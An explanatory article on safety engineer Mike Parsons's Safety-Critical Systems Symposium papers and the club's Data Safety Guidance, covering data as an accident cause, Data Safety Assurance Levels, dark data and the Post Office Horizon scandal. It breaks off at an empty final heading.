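# Mike Parsons's papers and talks at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium on data, autonomous systems and AI

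## Who is Mike Parsons, and what has he contributed to the symposium?

Mike Parsons is a British safety engineer and the director of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK-based professional network for people who build, study or regulate systems whose failure can cause harm. Since 2014 he has co-written at least sixteen papers for the club's annual conference, the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium (SSS), and he has edited most of the published volumes of its papers. He has written mainly about data as a cause of accidents, the safety of services that one organisation supplies to another, and autonomous systems, which can make and carry out operational decisions without a human controlling each one. He also chairs the club's Data Safety Initiative Working Group (DSIWG), which writes guidance on managing data that affects safety.

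### Career and roles

Parsons started work in 1988, on medical imaging systems. In a biographical note to Parsons (2020), *Dark Data and Safety*, an article for the club's newsletter, he dates his time "in the business of safety" from 1989. When he wrote the note, he was a safety engineer at CGI UK, an information technology company, where he worked on healthcare projects. By February 2022 he had moved to the University of York as a research fellow working on the assurance of autonomy, according to a profile in the newsletter issue whose lead article is McDermid (2022), *Safe, Ethical & Sustainable*. His post was in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which John McDermid, a professor of software engineering, then directed. The programme was a partnership with the Lloyd's Register Foundation, as is the university's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, launched in May 2024. It is unclear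 whether Parsons still holds a York post, because the programme for the February 2026 symposium gives his affiliation only as the SCSC.

His earlier employers included the technology company Logica and NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control. He told the newsletter that he was proudest of a project to build a tracking and monitoring system for the Ariane space launcher. He worked on the system for Logica and then installed it at the launch site in French Guiana. At Logica he also built up a safety practice and a wider community of safety engineers.

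Parsons became the club's programme and events coordinator in 2014 and succeeded Tim Kelly as managing director in 2019. His first indexed symposium paper also dates from 2014, so throughout this period he has written for a conference that he helps to organise. This is fairly ordinary in a club run largely by volunteers, but it makes the number of his papers a poor measure of his standing outside the club.

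The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Initiative* page still listed Parsons as the contact for the DSIWG's June 2026 meeting. He led the Service Assurance Working Group, which covers services rather than products, in October 2020 and February 2022. An undated biography on the data group's page describes him as chairing both groups, but at the 2026 symposium Kevin King of BAE Systems presented the service group's poster, while Parsons presented the one on data. Parsons also led a group on Covid-19 in 2020, which Peter Ladkin had taken over by early 2022.

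### The club, its symposium and its guidance

The Safety-Critical Systems Club first met in July 1991, with sponsorship from the British government, when computers were quickly being built into equipment on which lives depended. Newcastle University ran the club until 2016, when the University of York took over. Since December 2020 it has been a community interest company, a limited company that must use its assets to benefit a stated community, in this case safety practitioners in every sector. It publishes a newsletter and a peer-reviewed online journal, and runs seminars through the year.

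The symposium has taken place every year since 1993. It lasts three days, normally in early February, and the club publishes its proceedings as a book. Speakers originally came by invitation, but since 2013 the organisers have chosen most presentations from submitted abstracts. Parsons's part in the 2026 symposium, held in York, was fairly typical. He opened and closed the meeting, had a paper with the software engineer Chris Hobbs on the first day, and presented the data group's poster on the second. The next symposium, the 35th (SSS'27), is due in Bristol from 9 to 11 February 2027, with more than 65 talks, workshops and tutorials.

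The working groups are separate from the symposium. Their members meet during the year to draft guidance, which the club issues under the group's name rather than any individual's. At the Safety Critical Systems Symposium SSS'23, for instance, the proceedings and the groups' guidance were separate books. Parsons's symposium papers are therefore his and his co-authors' own work, but the Data Safety Guidance is the DSIWG's, even though he chairs the group.

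The Safety-Critical Systems Club has no power to regulate, and this guidance is neither law nor a formal standard like IEC 61508, the international standard on the functional safety of electronic systems. The club's *Working Groups* page lists the groups' purposes as sharing good practice, running research, writing guidance and influencing the development of standards. The current version of the Data Safety Guidance, issued in February 2026, has a first volume labelled "Normative", the word standards writers use for requirements as opposed to explanation. Those requirements bind an organisation only if it adopts them or agrees to them in a contract.

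The groups hope for more influence than that may suggest. The club's Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group called version 3 of its guidance a first step towards "Recognised Good Practice". The phrase matters in Britain because engineers there generally have to show that they have made a risk as low as is reasonably practicable, and accepted good practice is the usual starting point for deciding what is reasonable. Voluntary guidance can therefore become important if enough of an industry adopts it.

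### Hazard, safety case and assurance

The papers take some vocabulary for granted. Suppose that a hospital has an electronic prescribing system, which checks each new prescription against a database of drugs that are dangerous in combination. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm. Here, the database has gone out of date, so that a doctor who prescribes a dangerous pair sees no warning. The patient may still be safe, because a pharmacist may notice, but the hazard exists whether or not anyone is hurt. (Parsons gives drug-interaction databases as one of his own examples of data that become obsolete while people go on using them.)

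A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The hospital might claim that the system is acceptably safe for prescribing on its adult wards. It would then have to argue that the hazard of an out-of-date database is under control, using evidence such as the update log and the results of tests with known dangerous pairs. *Assurance* is the work of assembling enough argument and evidence to justify confidence in the claim. *Service assurance* applies the same idea to services. If an outside company maintains the database, the hospital needs grounds for relying on that company as well as on the software.

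The word "acceptably" matters in that definition. Parsons recalled advice from his first Logica project, in 1995, to "take a risk", and explained that safety engineering is about managing risk, not removing it altogether. A safety case is also seldom complete. Parsons notes that suppliers of off-the-shelf components often withhold assurance information for commercial reasons, or never had any. An engineer can then restrict how people use the component, add warnings or training, or rely on indirect evidence such as audit reports and the supplier's record in the sector. At a workshop during the 2025 symposium, reported in Safety Systems (2025), practitioners started from the view that any change to a system calls for at least a review of its safety case. On that view, the hospital would have to review its safety case if it bought its drug data from a new supplier.

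### The symposium papers

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's publications index lists sixteen symposium papers that Parsons wrote or co-wrote: six on data, five on services, three on autonomy and two on other subjects. The years below are those of the symposium, although the index dates the 2016 and 2026 papers to the preceding December, when the volumes came out.

| Symposium | Title | Co-authors | Theme |
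|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Stopping Data causing Harm: towards Standardisation | Paul Hampton | Data |
| 2015 | The Data Elephant | Paul Hampton | Data |
| 2016 | Accidents and Incidents: Viewing the World through Data Eyes | Paul Hampton | Data |
| 2017 | Data: Your Life in its Hands | Paul Hampton, Tom Adams | Data |
| 2018 | Data in Police and Criminal Justice Systems | Bill Blackburn, Paul Hampton | Data |
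| 2018 | Service-Based Safety Assurance | Alan Simpson, Craig Harris | Services |
| 2019 | The Principles of Service Assurance | Alan Simpson, Andy Scott, Nick Durston | Services |
| 2020 | A Service Perspective on Accidents | Kevin King, Mark Sujan | Services |
| 2022 | A Step-by-Step Methodology for Applying Service Assurance | James Catmur, Mike Sleath | Services |
| 2022 | Could the Introduction of Assured Autonomy Change Accident Outcomes? | Bernard Twomey, Chris Hobbs, Dewi Daniels, John McDermid | Autonomy |
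| 2023 | Dragons, Enigmas, Treasure Islands and Zombies: An Iconography of Risks Related to Dead Data | Paul Hampton | Data |
| 2023 | A Service Analysis of the Mont Blanc Tunnel Fire | Fathi Tarada, James Catmur, Kevin King | Services |
| 2023 | Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations: How the SMS has to Change | John McDermid | Autonomy |
| 2023 | What the first 100 years of the railways can teach us … (title shortened; the lessons are for self-driving vehicles) | Roger Rivett, Tom Anderson | Autonomy |
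| 2025 | Looking Beyond the Horizon | Dewi Daniels | Other |
| 2026 | Complex Systems Guidance: Learning from Surprises | Chris Hobbs | Other |

The count of sixteen is a minimum, and Parsons may well have written for the symposium before 2014. The club warns in its List of Papers and Articles published via the SCSC that it began extracting papers systematically only around 2013, when it left the publisher Springer and started publishing the proceedings itself, and that its records become patchier the further back they go. Most entries list authors alphabetically by first name, so the order of names doesn't show who led the work.

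Parsons had co-authors on all sixteen papers and talks. Paul Hampton, who has edited the club's newsletter since 2019, co-wrote all six of the data papers, and the two men have continued the subject in newsletter articles such as *Data Risk Cygnology* (2022) and *The Data Risk Zoo* (2023). The ideas in the data papers are therefore best credited to both men. Parsons has no regular co-author on the other themes. Simpson, King, Catmur, McDermid, Hobbs and Daniels each appear twice, and the remaining co-authors once.

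Several of these people have also helped run the club. Anderson, a professor of computing science at Newcastle, directed it from 1991 to 2016. Rivett became chair of its steering group in 2019, and Hampton and Daniels were members of that group in 2022. The papers draw on experience from several industries, but they come from a fairly small circle, so they don't provide an outside check on the club's guidance.

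The dates show a shift in Parsons's interests. He and Hampton produced a data paper every year from 2014 to 2018 and then only one more, in 2023. The service papers begin in 2018. The three autonomy papers date from 2022 and 2023, close to his known time at York. McDermid, who directed the programme where Parsons worked, co-wrote two of them. No title in the table mentions artificial intelligence.

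### The volumes he edited

AI does appear in the titles of the proceedings, and here the index can mislead. It enters Parsons as the "author" of whole volumes, among them *Developing Safer Complex Systems* (2025), when what he did was edit them. It has nine such volumes:

| Symposium | Proceedings | Co-editor |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Evolution of System Safety | Tim Kelly |
| 2019 | Engineering Safe Autonomy | Tim Kelly |
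| 2020 | Assuring Safe Autonomy | Mark Nicholson |
| 2021 | Systems and Covid-19 | Mark Nicholson |
| 2022 | Safer Systems: The Next 30 Years | Mark Nicholson |
| 2023 | The Future of Safe Systems | none listed |
| 2024 | Safe AI Systems | none listed |
| 2025 | Developing Safer Complex Systems | none listed |
| 2026 | AI and Safety Critical Systems | none listed |

The index contains no complete volumes from before 2018, but booksellers' records show that Parsons also edited *Engineering Systems for Safety* (2015) and *Developing Safe Systems* (2015, for the 2016 meeting) with Anderson. These bring the total to at least eleven volumes.

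An editor of proceedings collects other people's papers and need not agree with them. The index lists 21 papers from the 2026 volume, one of them co-written by Parsons. It lists none by him from the 2021 and 2024 volumes, one of which is *Safe AI Systems*. The 2025 volume includes Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, which argues that safety assurance often takes a narrow, technology-driven view and neglects the people and organisations around a system. Parsons may agree, but the argument is theirs, and the copyright line names their university. A standing notice in the club's newsletter likewise attributes opinions to the authors and not necessarily to their employers or the SCSC.

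The volumes are better evidence of what the club's members thought worth discussing in a given year. Parsons has also influenced that, since he leads the club's technical strategy and organises its events.

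## Why do Parsons and his co-authors treat data as a safety problem of its own?

Parsons and Hampton argue that faulty data can contribute to an accident just as faulty hardware or software can, but that safety engineers have given data far less attention. The abstracts of their six data papers outline the argument. Much of the detail is in the DSIWG's guidance from the same years, which starts from the same premises.

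### The argument and its origins

Hardware and software have had safety standards for decades. In *The Data Elephant*, Parsons and Hampton (2015) accept that these standards cover both subjects well, but complain that data have no standard and little guidance, a gap they call the elephant in the room. They argue that this gap matters more than it once did because engineers now use data to deploy, configure, operate, test and justify their systems. In a hospital's prescribing system, for example, the dose limits that the hospital sets are configuration data, and the patients' records are operational data. The made-up prescriptions that testers run through the system and the update log in the safety case are also data. If the made-up prescriptions are unrealistic, the system may pass its tests and still be dangerous.

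An experienced user can sometimes catch a wrong value. In the SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2017), the DSIWG warned that this defence is weakening, because systems now hold so much data, in such complex forms, that users are unlikely to spot errors. The group exempted only aviation from its complaint about standards. It put police and criminal justice at the other extreme, because it knew of no safety standard covering the vast quantities of data involved. Harney (2018), in *A Systems Engineering Approach to Data Risk*, found a similar gap in design practice, where engineers model how data flow through a system but not the properties of the data.

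*Stopping Data causing Harm* (Parsons and Hampton, 2014) traces the club's work on the subject to a seminar in December 2012. A working group from industry, universities, government and independent consultancy then met every six weeks during 2013. From the start, its members planned to write material that could be added to existing standards.

The idea of treating data as a safety problem of its own is older than the group. Alastair Faulkner (2002), in *Safer Data*, discussed the use of data in a railway control system at the Safety-Critical Systems Club's tenth symposium. Faulkner's doctoral summary, *Data integrity*, sets out a fuller case. Faulkner argued that engineers tend to think of data as just an aspect of software, so they often leave it out of their hazard analysis. They then set no integrity requirements for the data, which hides its importance. Faulkner supported this with a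 literature review and a survey of industrial practice, and proposed treating data as a separate component of a system. The club's list of papers shows that Faulkner and Mark Nicholson also presented a framework for assessing "data-centric" systems in 2014, at the same meeting as Parsons and Hampton's first data paper. Parsons and Hampton therefore seem to have inherited the main idea. Their own contribution was to apply it across many industries and to re-examine old accidents with it in mind.

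### Re-reading accidents

In *Accidents and Incidents*, their paper for the 2016 symposium, Parsons and Hampton (2015) re-examined known aviation and shipping accidents "from a data perspective". According to the abstract, they thought people had marginalised data as a contributor to accidents, intentionally or not. They concluded that there is a data problem and always has been.

The abstract names no accidents, but the DSIWG opened its 2017 guidance with one that illustrates such a reading. On 4 March 2015, the crew of a Turkish Airlines Airbus A330 abandoned their first approach to Kathmandu, Nepal. On the second, the aircraft touched down left of the runway's centre line, with its left main wheels off the paved surface. It ran onto soft soil, the nose gear collapsed, and the aircraft was a write-off.

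The data item here was a set of coordinates in the aircraft's navigation database. The coordinates were wrong and out of date, so they had lost two properties, accuracy and timeliness. A flight guidance system steers towards the runway position stored in its database. If that position is to the left of the real runway, the aircraft will arrive to the left too, even if every computer on board is working perfectly. An engineer who looked only for broken hardware or a programming error could miss the cause.

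One principle in the guidance is that engineers should either show that data have the properties they need before a system uses them, or build the system to cope if they don't. At Kathmandu, somebody could have compared the stored coordinates with current ones before the flight. Failing that, an independent check on the aircraft's position, such as the crew looking at the runway, might have revealed the error during the approach.

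That last defence also failed, and Nepal's investigators gave it more weight than the database. They concluded that the probable cause was the crew's decision to continue below the height at which they should have broken off the approach, and to land without an adequate view of the runway. The two explanations are compatible, because the same decision might well have ended in a normal landing if the coordinates had been correct, and a crew that insisted on seeing the runway would probably have gone around again even with the wrong ones. Looking for data errors can reveal a cause that is obscured when the crew is blamed, but the short account in the guidance leaves out the crew's decision, which is just as serious an omission.

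The DSIWG also used near misses, and opened the SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2016) with a Qantas Boeing 737 that seemed nose-heavy on take-off in May 2014. The pilots had to pull back hard to get it off the ground, and it exceeded its calculated take-off safety speed by about 25 knots. Airlines use passenger data to work out how an aircraft is balanced, and errors in that data were the main cause. The flight continued safely. Both examples come from aviation, which the group had singled out for taking data seriously, so rules for data evidently don't prevent every accident of this kind.

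Hindsight is a bigger difficulty. Anyone who searches accident reports for data will find some, particularly if they define data as broadly as the DSIWG does. The group's 2016 list has 23 types, including requirements, instruction manuals, staff training records and source code, and it is hard to think of an accident that involved none of these. Parsons and Hampton also selected their cases. The results can't show how often data cause accidents, or whether the problem is getting worse.

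They could fairly reply that they only had to show that data errors do contribute to accidents, and a few clear cases are enough for that. Existing statistics are also a poor guide, because investigators who don't look for data problems are unlikely to record them. Faulkner (2020) adds in *Data, Data Everywhere* that a data failure may leave no physical trace comparable to skid marks on a road. This explains why good figures are scarce. A better test would have assessors apply the same written definition of a data failure to every accident in one industry over a fixed period. None of the abstracts mentions a count like that.

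### Whether data differ from software

The foreword to the guidance says that data are causing harm, then adds that this is not strictly accurate, since data alone can neither cause nor prevent it. This does little to weaken the case for treating data as a safety problem, because a program that nobody runs is also harmless, and safety standards should still cover software. But it does mean that engineers have to judge whether data are safe for each particular use. The guidance gives the example of a ship's chart display that covers such a wide area that small shallow features disappear from the screen. The chart data may be perfectly accurate, but the way the system displays them creates a danger.

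The objection that data are simply part of software is harder to answer. IEC 61508 defines software broadly enough to include data, while the DSIWG's 2016 list includes software as a type of data, on the grounds that this is helpful "from some perspectives". If each category can contain the other, the boundary between them is at least partly a matter of convenience.

There are still good practical reasons to treat data separately. Data can become wrong without anyone touching the system, as when an airport changes and the database doesn't. Faulkner's survey for *Data integrity* also found that the developers of data-intensive systems often produce the data separately from the rest of the system, and that the data may pass through several organisations on the way. In the 2020 article, Faulkner warns against assuming that changes to data will go through the procedures that normally control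 changes to a system. A company with excellent software engineering could therefore still handle its data carelessly.

Faulkner's article also describes a thought experiment in which engineers are designing a system with a demanding safety function. They choose the conventional solution, two channels that are built differently and must agree, so that one mistake is unlikely to defeat both. At the last minute, somebody proposes a database running on generic hardware and software, and claims that failures of the hardware and software have no effect on safety because all the system's behaviour is in the database. An assessor would then have to ask what it means for data to be diverse or to form two channels, and existing standards offer little help.

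Faulkner's conclusion that the debate over whether data are a separate component "is over" seems premature, because the assessor could reply that a database which determines everything a system does is really a program, and hold it to the software standard. But the thought experiment does expose a loophole. If a standard has strict rules for code and hardly any for data, designers can avoid the rules by moving behaviour from code into data. That is a good argument for regulating the data, whether or not they count as software. The DSIWG took a similarly practical view in 2016, when it hoped that future standards would adopt its ideas and that a separate data document might eventually be unnecessary.

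### Healthcare and criminal justice

Two papers on particular sectors followed the general argument. *Data: Your Life in its Hands* (Parsons, Hampton and Adams, 2017) examined how UK healthcare organisations manage safety-related data. According to the abstract, the paper presents case studies in which data contributed to harm, and supplements the existing guidance on health IT with new material. The abstract doesn't identify the cases, although the DSIWG's guidance mentions patients who received higher doses of radiation than planned.

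In *Data in Police and Criminal Justice Systems*, Blackburn, Parsons and Hampton (2018) moved further from traditional safety engineering by focusing on harm to innocent people whose records are wrong. Their examples include wrong offence codes, misspelt names and records that age prematurely. The abstract lists nine types of error: reuse, ageing, biasing, dissociation, masking, overload, misapplication, mismatch and falsification. It doesn't define them, but dissociation presumably means that a record has become separated from the person or facts it describes.

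The authors single out falsification and consider unintentional causes as well as malicious ones. Sorting errors this way is useful because they need different remedies. Software can reject an offence code that doesn't exist, but it will probably accept a false allegation in the correct format. Errors also need correcting after they are found. Faulkner pointed out in 2020 that errors in a criminal justice database remain unless someone has the resources to correct them.

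### Dead data

*Dragons, Enigmas, Treasure Islands and Zombies* (Parsons and Hampton, 2023) is about data whose purpose nobody remembers. Software that has evolved over many years accumulates constants, starting values and configuration settings, often with little or no documentation. The system may no longer use some of these values, and it may ignore others that it should use. The abstract divides the subject into dead data, hidden data and change data.

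Suppose a hospital's prescribing system still contains a maximum dose for a medicine the hospital stopped buying years ago. A programmer can't tell by looking at the number whether any part of the software still reads it. If none does, the number does no harm until a programmer mistakes it for a current limit. If some forgotten routine does, the system might apply the old limit to a new product, but deleting the number might break something else.

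The abstract compares the problem to one that programmers know from DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. Dead code is in a program because of a development error and can never run, and developers are expected to remove it. Deactivated code is there on purpose, perhaps for a different model of aircraft, and developers have to show that it won't run by accident. For data, the equivalent first step would be to find out whether an unused value is there on purpose.

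The dragons, enigmas, treasure islands and zombies are among the names and images that Parsons and Hampton use for these risks. They think such imagery helps the people who maintain old software to notice and identify problems. The abstract doesn't explain what each one stands for. A zombie may be a value that everyone thinks is dead but still affects the system, and a treasure island may be valuable data that the system ignores, but these are guesses. The abstract also doesn't mention any trial of whether developers who learn the names find more problems than those who don't.

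The two men used animals in a similar way in the club's newsletter, where "Data Risk Cygnology" (October 2022) sorted data safety risks into types. Cygnology would be the study of swans, so the title presumably alludes to "black swans", rare events that hardly anyone expects. A year later, *The Data Risk Zoo* (Hampton and Parsons, 2023) extended the idea and worked towards a more formal set of terms.

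### The Post Office Horizon scandal

"Looking Beyond the Horizon", which Parsons and Dewi Daniels presented at the 2025 symposium, is about the Post Office's Horizon computer system. The Post Office prosecuted more than 700 sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches, for theft, false accounting and related offences because of technical faults in Horizon. The accusations continued from 1999 to 2015 (Hampton, 2024, *SCSC Statement on the Post Office Horizon*).

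Hampton also reported on the talk in the SCSC's *Safety Systems* (2025). Daniels analysed the scandal with the Swiss cheese model, in which an organisation's defences are slices of cheese and an accident happens when the holes line up. He thought some of the Post Office's slices were mostly holes, and blamed a lack of competence, curiosity and integrity. He also criticised the legal presumption that computers work correctly, and thought the legal system favoured the rich, noting that the Post Office had spent £250 million on legal fees.

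Parsons then presented a general model with eight layers, each with typical problems and possible remedies, and an eight-step plan for improvement. The remedies concerned information, competence, management, culture and support. He acknowledged that many of them were already in the Nimrod review, the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The harder problem may therefore be getting organisations to act on advice they already have.

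Parsons also explained that the SCSC would not normally regard Horizon as a safety system, but had decided to extend its remit to any computer-based system or service that could cause harm. The club proposed that an organisation relying on computer evidence in court should, if challenged, have to show that the whole system, including its data, is reliable. It also proposed that both sides in a dispute should have access to technical experts, and that those experts should have access to the software and data.

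Horizon closely resembles the cases that worried Blackburn, Parsons and Hampton in 2018, since false records led to innocent people being convicted. It gives less support to the claim that data are a separate problem. Some of the trouble was in how data were handled, because sub-postmasters could not see when someone changed their figures remotely. But the club also criticised poor coding and inadequate fault logging, and Thimbleby (2024), in *Seeing beyond the Post Office Horizon*, blamed bad programming and a poor IT culture. The club recommended its guidance on service assurance for such situations, because the harm had come from systems, organisations, agreements, people and processes acting together within a service.

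## How did the papers and talks feed into the working groups' guidance?

Parsons worked on the papers and the Data Safety Guidance at the same time, and each influenced the other. When he and Hampton presented their first data paper in February 2014, the DSIWG had already been meeting for a year, and the paper was partly a report on its progress. The group explains in a short history, published with version 3.7 of the guidance (SCSC, 2025), that members have presented papers at the symposium and elsewhere "to help disseminate information". The best-documented example of an idea that entered the guidance is dark data, which came from a statistician's book, not a symposium paper.

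### From the first draft to version 4.0

The Safety-Critical Systems Club called its December 2012 seminar "How to Stop Data Causing Harm". According to the club's list of meetings, its Data Safety Initiative Working Group (DSIWG) first met on 24 January 2013 at Logica, one of Parsons's former employers. The group issued version 1.0 of its guidance on 31 January 2014 as a draft for outsiders to review. Versions 1.2 and 1.3 followed for the 2015 and 2016 symposia, and the group released version 2.0 at the February 2017 symposium.

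In version 3.0 of the SCSC's guidance, from January 2018, the group separated the normative text from informative text, which suggests ways to meet the requirements, and discursive text, which gives background. It kept this version "current" for several years so that organisations could show compliance with a fixed target. The yearly updates mostly added material around this core. Version 3.2 (2020) added a section on machine learning and an account of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and version 3.4 (2022) added advice on adapting the likelihood calculation to a particular project.

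Version 4.0, from February 2026, is a major rewrite in three volumes. The first contains the requirements, the SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance (Volume 2)* (2026) explains how to carry them out, and its *Data Safety Guidance (Volume 3)* (2026) explains the reasons for them. The process is "substantially the same", but the number of objectives has risen from 14 in version 3.7 to 50, of which 47 are compulsory. An organisation that complied with version 3.7 may therefore not comply with version 4.0.

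The SCSC intends that anyone who conforms to version 4.0 also conforms to earlier versions, but there is at least one exception. Version 3.7 says that engineers "shall" review past accidents and incidents involving data, whereas version 4.0 says only that they "should", so a project can skip the review if it documents a good reason. This change is surprising because the requirement is the one most closely related to Parsons and Hampton's work on accidents.

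### How the method works

Five of the six principles in version 4.0 are adaptations of principles for software safety that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly published in 2013. The sixth is new. In plain terms, they ask engineers to:

1. define safety requirements for any data that could contribute to a hazard;
2. preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them down into more detailed ones;
3. show that the system and its data meet the requirements;
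4. find and reduce any hazards that arise from the way the system uses its data;
5. seek more confidence in the evidence where data contribute more to the risk;
6. keep all of this up to date when the system, its data or its use changes.

The group based its four-phase process for applying the principles on ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. Engineers first describe the system and list its important data. To help with this, Version 3.7 lists 25 types of data, plus a further category for data about how far the system can be trusted.

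They then ask what could go wrong if the data lost a property that safety depends on. Version 3.7 lists 23 properties. Version 4.0 adds a property called clarity, to cover cases where data exist but the people who need them don't know they exist or can't find them. Engineers can work through the properties in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team uses prompts such as "partial loss" or "too late" to think of possible failures.

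In the third phase, the engineers combine the severity and likelihood of each risk into a Data Safety Assurance Level (DSAL), from 0 to 4. The DSAL indicates how rigorous the assurance needs to be, not the probability of failure, which would be hard to calculate for most data. Finally, they decide whether to avoid, accept, transfer or treat the risk. Version 3.7 lists more than 100 possible treatments and shows how strongly the group recommends each one at each DSAL.

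Organisations can also start with a questionnaire that gives a rough score for their overall data risk. In the DSIWG's worked example, about an imaginary health and social care system, the manufacturer scores 26 and the health organisation buying the system scores 43. The manufacturer's score is lower partly because it expects its contract to make the customer liable for claims and ultimately responsible for patient safety. The score is a reasonable measure of the manufacturer's exposure, but the contract doesn't reduce the risk to patients.

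### Working out a DSAL

The tables in version 3.7 can be applied to the hospital prescribing system described earlier. Suppose an outside company sends the hospital a new drug-interaction database every month, but staff have missed several updates. The database has lost the property of timeliness. A missing warning about a newly discovered dangerous pair of drugs could kill a patient, and the guidance classes a single death as "major".

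To estimate the likelihood, the hospital considers five characteristics:

| Characteristic | The hospital's situation | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity: how directly an error leads to an accident | A possible use of the data could lead to one | Medium |
| Dependency: how far people rely on the data | Doctors also use their own knowledge | Medium |
| Prevention: how easy it is to guard against errors | A date check would be easy, but the hospital has none | Not applicable |
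| Detection: whether anyone else might notice | A pharmacist reviews prescriptions | Medium |
| Correction: how easy it is to fix or work around errors | Staff can consult another source, with some effort | Medium |

The overall likelihood is medium, so the hospital reads the DSAL from the middle column of the guidance's matrix:

| Severity | High likelihood | Medium likelihood | Low likelihood |
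|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Significant | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Major | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Catastrophic | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The result is DSAL3. At this level the group highly recommends automatic checks and a clear owner for the data throughout their life. If the hospital installs a check that rejects an expired database, it can rate prevention as low. The overall likelihood is the lowest rating that applies, so it also becomes low, and the risk falls to DSAL2.

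The group admits that taking the lowest rating "might seem non-intuitive". The rule is reasonable if one good barrier can stop the error, but it also lets one favourable answer override four bad ones. For example, the date check would miss an old file if the supplier put a new date on it.

The choice of severity matters just as much. Every ward uses the same database, so several patients might die before anyone noticed the problem. Under the guidance, that would be "catastrophic", which gives DSAL4 without the check and DSAL3 with it. Two competent assessors could easily disagree by a level. The group expects organisations to adapt the tables, but asks them to record how.

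The hospital would also find that the detailed treatment tables cover only five of the 25 types of data. Reference data, the type that best fits a drug-interaction database, isn't among them. The group encourages users to extend the tables themselves.

### Machine learning and large language models

In version 3.6 of the SCSC's guidance, from February 2024, the group considered large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. It noted that they depend heavily on data, but concluded that most of the identified hazards came from society, the wider system or the algorithm, and so were outside the guidance's scope. It thought biased, misinterpreted and perhaps falsified data were still relevant. It also added a subsection on hallucinations, the false statements that these models can present as fact.

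In version 3.7, that subsection warns that developers may never eliminate hallucinations and that relying on a model's output without verifying it can be dangerous. It recommends diverse, balanced training data and human assessment of the model's behaviour. The group then prints long answers from two unnamed AI systems about the dangers of hallucination. The answers are generic, and the group doesn't mention checking them, which is odd given the warning it has just made.

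The advice on machine learning more generally is stronger. Recordings of real life contain few dangerous events, because engineers work to make such events rare, and staging them may be too risky or expensive. Developers can add simulated examples, but too many could make the system worse in ordinary conditions. The group advises against using data from the same sources or simulators for both training and validation, since a shared flaw could go unnoticed. It says there is no general agreement on how much data is enough. It is cautious about statistical arguments, such as those based on millions of miles of driving, because other safety-critical industries have generally found them inadequate.

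Version 3.7 also gained an appendix on AI and autonomy, which covers ten risks, including job losses, economic inequality, the erosion of privacy and existential risk. Many of these are societal hazards that the group had excluded from its scope a year earlier. The appendix is mostly general discussion, and the detailed treatment tables leave out machine-learning data, although the guidance lists it as one of the 25 data types. An engineer who assigns a DSAL to a poor set of training data would therefore find few specific treatments for it.

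In version 4.0 of the guidance, the SCSC accepts that data safety has to cover societal harm and indirect harm from misinformation, although it still concentrates on physical harm. The foreword mentions the poisoning of training data, and one requirement is to analyse how malicious data could affect a system. None of the 50 objectives mentions AI by name. The group moved its detailed advice on AI to Volume 2 and plans further work on LLMs.

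### How dark data entered the guidance

David Hand, a British statistician, published *Dark Data* in January 2020. He uses the term for data that are missing, hidden or misleading, whether or not anyone knows it, and divides them into fifteen kinds. Hand gave the DSIWG a presentation that year, and the group went through his list at its meeting on 7 October. Parsons described the discussion in the club's newsletter later that month and gave examples from safety engineering for most of the kinds.

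One kind is data that people don't know are missing. Parsons's example was the loss of Covid-19 test records in England's Test and Trace programme, where the organisation handling the records didn't know for some time that rows were missing from a spreadsheet. He thought this kind probably carried the highest safety risk, because it can change the whole picture people base their decisions on. The group also discussed what to do when missing data turn up again. An organisation could apply them, ignore them, mention the gap without taking the data into account, or analyse their impact before deciding. Parsons wrote that it should also examine the decisions it made while the data were missing.

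Another kind arises when people select only some of the cases. An engineer might keep the test runs that succeeded and discard those that failed. Every result in the safety case would then be genuine, but together they would make the system look safer than it is.

Parsons reported that the meeting decided to add an appendix on dark data to version 3.3, due in February 2021. The list of changes in the SCSC's version 3.3 includes new sections on dark data and Covid-19. Version 3.7 still has the appendix, with all fifteen kinds of dark data and a chart of the lost test records. Two of Parsons's examples also appear almost word for word in the main text of version 3.7, one about machine-learning data that lack unusual cases and the other about unrealistic synthetic data for autonomous vehicles.

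The group later added "dazzle data", its term for data that are obscured rather than missing. The subject had started with an idea from a book, and about six years later the group made it a condition of conformance in version 4.0. Engineers now have to consider missing, hidden and obscured data, assess the impact of any that are missing or hidden, and analyse how the system might behave without them.

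Nobody can list data they don't know are missing, but simple checks can reveal a loss. One treatment in version 3.7 is to compare the size of a dataset before and after it moves between systems. Counting the rows sent and received would probably have revealed the missing test records.

Parsons clearly helped to spread the idea, but it is hard to say how much he influenced its adoption. His article and the appendix came out of the same meeting, so the article is good evidence of how the idea reached the guidance, but weak evidence that the article itself caused the change.

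### Weaker links between the papers and the guidance

Other connections rest on similar wording or dates. Six of the nine types of error in the 2018 paper on criminal justice, including ageing, masking and falsification, also appear in version 3.7's list of ways that data cause problems. The guidance illustrates falsification with police notes with made-up times. It defines "disassociation" as several records where there should be one, such as two files for the same person under slightly different names. The paper may have meant the same thing by "dissociation". The terms could have passed from the paper to the group or the other way round.

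The appendix on "data cygnology" in version 3.7 has the same unusual name as Parsons and Hampton's newsletter article of October 2022. The appendix cites websites that the group consulted in December 2022 and January 2023, so the group probably wrote it for version 3.5, which came out in February 2023. The appendix seems to have drawn on the article, although both could have come from an earlier discussion.

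The guidance seems to have covered the Post Office Horizon scandal before Parsons and Daniels gave their symposium talk on it. The DSIWG consulted the sources for its account in January 2024, a year before the talk. The guidance appears to give less attention to dead data, the subject of the 2023 paper, since the detailed index to version 3.7 has no entry for them.

The papers, talks and guidance have overlapping authorship, which makes it difficult to trace the influence more precisely. Parsons and Hampton were among the five people who wrote the updates for version 3.7, so they could have carried ideas in either direction without citing anything. More than 70 people contributed across all versions, including Faulkner, Harney and McDermid.

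### Services and complex systems

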